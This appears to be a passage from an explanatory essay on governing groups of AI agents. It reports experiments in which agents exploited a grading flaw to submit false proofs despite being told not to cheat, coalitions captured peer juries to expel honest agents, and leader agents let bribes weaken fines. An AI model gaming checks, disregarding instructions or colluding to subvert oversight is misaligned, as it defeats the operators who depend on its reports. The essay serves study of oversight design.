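In the four-module example with a common cause, adding 96 voters reduces wrong approvals from 1.03% to 1.00%. A separate check that catches nine in ten wrong approvals would reduce them to about 0.1%, but it has to be able to catch the shared mistakes. If the model that misread a policy also writes the tests for it, the tests may contain the same misreading.

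Tests are the best addition when somebody can state the rule exactly. In He and Yu's permission case, ordinary software could work out what the account would be able to change after the request and reject anything outside its permitted area. This check would take a fraction of a second, and no number of mistaken agents could overrule it. For an invoice, a program can compare the bank details and amount with the purchase order.

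A proof is worth the extra effort when there are too many cases to test and one exception would be serious. For example, it could show that no sequence of permitted changes gives an ordinary account control of the infrastructure. As with proofs about protocols, someone still has to check the definitions.

A human check is more useful when nobody can write the rule in advance and the decision can wait. The reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the agents. A reviewer who reads only their unanimous summary may repeat their mistake, but calling the supplier on a number the company already had can reveal that the invoice is forged. deVadoss and Artzt point out that people can't approve decisions made in a fraction of a second, so the car needs an automatic check, preferably using a sensor that doesn't fail when the cameras do.

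A company can also look for shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite. For an invoice, the two claims could be "this invoice is genuine" and "this invoice is not genuine". An agent that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two agents that accept both for the same invoice share an error. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of written answers, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It misses agents that are consistently wrong, so a low count doesn't show that the agents are reliable.

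More voters help when mistakes are mostly random, or when the main worry is that an attacker will take over one agent. In Kohli's panel, five judges provided 90% as many effective votes as nine. A company with five reasonably different agents would therefore probably gain more by spending money on checking invoices with suppliers than by spending the same amount on four more agents.

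## A hundred agents judging one another: juries and coalitions

Besides voting on outside matters such as an invoice, agents in larger groups may have to judge one another's work and decide what to do about members that cheat. In two studies from 2026, Google DeepMind set a hundred agents to work on the same mathematical problems. In one study, the agents had no way to stop others from cheating, while in the other they could retract false results and expel the agents responsible.

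### False proofs in a shared library

Paglieri and colleagues describe the earlier experiment in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026). According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they wanted to see how a large group collaborates and had not planned to test its honesty. They asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 conjectures in the proof assistant Lean, and told them not to cheat. The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library. A grading program checked each submission and added every accepted proof to the library.

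According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, the agents correctly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the grading program that let it pass off false proofs as real ones. Within another 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34.

| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the flaw despite the instructions | 9% |
| Refused at first, then used it | 5% |
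| Objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

The method spread through the library, where agents looking for good technique found false proofs and copied them. They could also see that nobody had punished the cheats, and one agent concluded that the warning against cheating "now appears to be a bluff". The honest agents had another reason to give up. The first accepted proof closed a problem to everybody else, so an agent could spend a long time on a real proof and then lose the problem to a false one.

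The objectors warned other agents, proposed repairs and filed reports through a feedback channel that nobody read during the run. Some stopped work in protest. But they had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or punish its author.

Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated, far fewer than the 33 faults that a group of this size can tolerate. A vote of the whole group might still have failed to remove the false proofs. Removal would have needed 67 votes, so the 24 objectors would have had to persuade 43 of the 62 agents that had noticed nothing. A jury could help by making a few agents stop their own work and examine another agent's. Seven jurors for each of 71 proofs would mean 497 reviews, compared with 7,100 if every agent reviewed every proof.

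Paglieri and colleagues argue that repairing the grading program would not be enough, because agents looking for flaws can find new ones faster than people can fix them. They draw on Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources, and recommend penalties that increase with repeated offences, along with ways to settle disputes.

### Juries that can expel

DeepMind tested tools of this kind in *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports that the researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions, again with 100 agents and 71 conjectures. Most of the agents ran on two newer models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Argon. The agents could review one another's work, and juries decided on sanctions.

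Without these tools, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent, similar to the 48% (34 out of 71) in the earlier run. With the tools, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and sanctioned no honest agents, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another.

The task suited juries well because a juror that examines a false proof carefully can establish that it is false, so honest jurors have good reason to reach the same verdict. Jurors deciding whether an invoice is genuine would be more likely to make the same mistakes.

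Expulsion also stops an agent that punishment doesn't deter, whereas a fine may not. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested fines in a simulated town of ten agents, all running on a Grok model. The agents could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and commit arson. One of them, Anchor, had instructions to create conflict. In one study, Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one turn. Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict it was supposed to create. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, so a group that relies on accusers needs a way to protect those accusers.

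In DeepMind's simulations, a dishonest coalition of about half the agents could take over the peer juries and use them to expel honest agents.

### Why a small jury doesn't inherit the group's limit

In a vote of 100 agents with 33 colluders, a quorum of 67 always includes at least 34 honest votes, which is a majority. A randomly chosen jury can have a majority of colluders. If a third of a large population colludes, a jury of seven has about 2.3 colluders on average, but some juries have four or more.

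A jury can err by expelling an innocent agent or by acquitting a colluder. The table assumes that colluders always vote together to protect their own members and expel others, and that honest jurors always recognise the truth.

| Votes needed to expel, out of 7 | A third collude: innocent agent expelled | A third collude: guilty colluder expelled | Half collude: either result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 83% | 50% |
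| 5 | 4.5% | 57% | 23% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 26% | 6% |
| 7 | 0.05% | 6% | 0.8% |

Five votes is the PBFT quorum for seven nodes, which can tolerate two faults. But 43% of these juries contain at least three colluders, which puts them over that limit even though the population as a whole is at most slightly over its own. In a population of exactly 100 with 33 colluders, which is within the limit, the chance of expelling an innocent agent is still 16% if expulsion requires four votes and 3.8% if it requires five.

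A higher threshold protects innocent agents but lets more guilty ones stay. One way to reduce this problem is to require five votes for a verdict either way, and to draw a new jury if neither side gets five. With a third of the population colluding, the colluders would then win about 7% of cases, compared with 17% under a simple majority, and a case would take 1.6 juries on average.

The group must also limit repeated accusations. With a threshold of five votes and a new jury each time, a coalition that accuses the same innocent agent 15 times has an even chance of expelling it. Successful attacks also make later ones easier. If 33 colluders in a group of 100 expelled 34 honest agents, the colluders would make up half of the remaining 66.

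Larger juries help as long as honest agents are a clear majority. If a third of the agents collude, the chance of a dishonest majority on the jury falls from 17% with seven jurors to 5.6% with 21 and 0.7% with 51. If exactly half collude, the chance is 50% for any odd number of jurors, and if more than half collude, a larger jury raises the chance. This fits DeepMind's finding that coalitions captured juries when they made up about half of the group, but small juries are at risk well below that share.

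All these figures assume a fair draw. A coalition could fill a jury of volunteers, and if jurors are chosen by reputation, its members could behave well until they are selected. Whoever runs the draw could also rig it.

### Jurors from outside, and police

EconoTimes reports that independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better than ordinary peer juries. If the jurors come from outside the working group, a coalition gains nothing by recruiting more workers. It has to corrupt the jurors, so the jury's resistance depends on who appoints them and whether they can be bribed.

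*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) studied bribery in 4,320 repeated five-player games. Each group had a leader responsible for maintaining cooperation, who could fine members that failed to contribute. Members could offer the leader private payments. Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna fined free riders less if they offered bribes, even when the leaders were instructed to put the group's earnings first. In groups running on Claude Haiku 5.5, members rarely offered bribes, but leaders set fines so badly that the groups lost some of the gains from cooperation.

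Publishing the contributions, bribes and fines had mixed effects on how much members contributed. A company that appoints police agents would therefore do better to prevent private payments and messages to them than to rely on disclosure. It could also rotate the police so that a coalition can't influence the same few agents for long.

Agents may also be unwilling to use the power to expel. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managed a shared fishery and could pass laws, including laws that removed members. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the chance that the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points. When there was too little food for everyone, that advantage disappeared. The agents drafted laws that would have saved the rest of the group by removing one member, but voted those laws down. Their reluctance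 is easy to defend when that member has done nothing wrong. But a single sentence of framing also changed how readily they sacrificed one another, so their votes are a poor basis for deciding punishments.

### Three organisations, one of them cheating

Every agent in the DeepMind experiments worked for the same organisation, which could have stepped in at any time. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined a harder case in Study 4, their last experiment in the simulated town. They divided the ten agents among three organisations, with three in A, three in B and four in C, including Anchor. The rules prohibited all crimes, and any agent could report one.

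In half of the runs, C hosted the platform. Its server checked every action, kept the only log and judged every report. In the other half, the organisations used CoordX, a system in which they share a record of signed entries. An action took effect only if every organisation except the proposing agent's had checked and admitted the entry. A report of a crime succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's found the entry for that crime.

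In some runs, C cheated by letting its own agents commit crimes, deleting those crimes from its log and filing false reports against agents of A and B. Ordinary code carried out the cheating, so it did not depend on what C's agents chose. The table gives totals for five runs of each kind.

| Who checked actions | Was C honest? | Crimes committed | Attempts refused | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
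| C's server | Yes | 0 | 69 | – |
| C's server | No | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| The other organisations | Yes | 0 | 88 | – |
| The other organisations | No | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

When C cheated as host, its server also rejected all 42 genuine complaints about its agents. Under the shared record, C claimed to have admitted its own agents' crimes 79 times, but A and B refused every one.

These results follow from the design, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge. If A and B check correctly and an action needs their consent, C can't get a forbidden action through. The experiment confirms that the software worked as designed. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also built the system they tested, although they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

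The agents of A and B neither stopped reporting crimes when their complaints failed nor tried to retaliate, though Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected one or the other. The agents' complaints rose from three on the first day to 24 on the second, although C had upheld none of them. No agent proposed removing any of C's agents, though the rules allowed it. It would therefore be unwise to count on agents to notice that the institution judging them is corrupt, or to replace it.

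### What the shared record relies on

Three organisations are too few to reach Byzantine agreement if one may cheat and messages may be late; at least four are needed. The design in Study 4 avoids this limit by requiring something weaker than agreement.

It relies first on a rule that requires no judgment. Each organisation only had to check which tool an agent was trying to use, and the tools for committing crimes were forbidden. An honest organisation that can see the entry can't be persuaded to give a different answer. If the rule had been "refuse misleading messages", A and B would have needed judgment, and a language model in that role could make mistakes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that agents in the town could still insult or mislead one another by permitted means.

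Signatures ensure that C can't invent an action by one of A's agents, but they don't prevent crime by themselves. In an earlier study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues had the agents sign every action without enforcing any rule, and the crime level didn't differ meaningfully from the level in the unsigned version.

The design also needs at least one honest organisation among the checkers. If A and C conspired against B, they could both falsely accuse one of B's agents of a crime, and B would have no say in the verdict. Requiring them to produce an entry with that agent's valid signature would prevent this.

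Every organisation can also veto the others' actions. An action by A needs consent from both B and C, so C could have stopped all of A's and B's activity by refusing everything or switching off its computer. The scripted cheater never tried this and applied the rules honestly to its rivals. The experiment therefore shows that a cheater could not commit crimes, but provides little evidence about whether it could bring the town to a halt.

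Finally, one simulator still carried out the actions, and the agents could not attack it or the protocol. Real organisations would also have to decide which of two valid actions comes first. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) explains that the system shows conflicts without resolving them. A rule can check an entry, the entries it follows and any it cites, but not other entries that follow the same predecessor.

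Suppose C has £40,000 and signs two entries at about the same time, one paying it all to A and the other paying it all to B. Each entry is valid given what came before, so every organisation admits both. The record can label the money "spent twice", and C's signatures prove that it signed both entries, but nothing in the record determines whether A or B gets paid.

*From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) considers a similar design for agents that deal with businesses. The design uses the AT Protocol, in which each account keeps its own set of signed records. The application must again order records from different accounts. Because account holders can change their records, it must also preserve old versions. Finally, it must decide whether the person who controls an account has authority to act for the company.

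Adding a fourth organisation would solve both the veto and the ordering problem, if at most one of the four cheats. The three that did not propose an action would check it, and two matching answers would decide whether it goes ahead. The cheater could neither force through a forbidden action nor block a permitted one. The four organisations could also run PBFT to order C's two payments, so that only the first counted.

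### One owner or several

For agents with one owner, a trusted server is usually the better choice. In Study 4, an honest central server prevented every crime, as the shared record did, but the server needs no agreement among rivals. The owner can also correct a mistaken verdict or bring back an expelled agent. In DeepMind's earlier experiment, somebody reading the feedback channel could have stopped the false proofs within minutes, without waiting for a jury.

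The owner can run PBFT on four separately administered servers if it still worries that a single server will fail or be broken into. The agents would be clients of those servers, so even a coalition of half the agents would have no vote on what the record contains. Juries can help the owner find cheats, but the owner can treat their verdicts as recommendations, at least for penalties as serious as expulsion.

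Rival companies have no server that all of them trust, because somebody has to run it. They should count votes by organisation instead of by agent. A vote among ten equal agents can tolerate three faulty ones, but C controlled four, so its dishonesty alone would have exceeded the limit.

C's own agents filed 15 of the 42 complaints about Anchor's crimes, and Anchor committed more crimes against its colleagues (39) than against the other organisations' agents (32). The honesty of C's agents made no difference, because C's operator controlled the server. An operator can also change its agents' instructions or take over their signing keys, so it is safer to treat all its agents as a single voter.

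When rivals share a record, each of them holds a copy of every entry. If a buyer's agent writes its highest acceptable price in an entry, the seller can read it. The companies also have to agree in advance on the rules and on what happens when the rules don't cover a dispute. If C's agent misled B's agent in a message that broke no rule, B would have to rely on a contract and a court, and could use the signed message as evidence.
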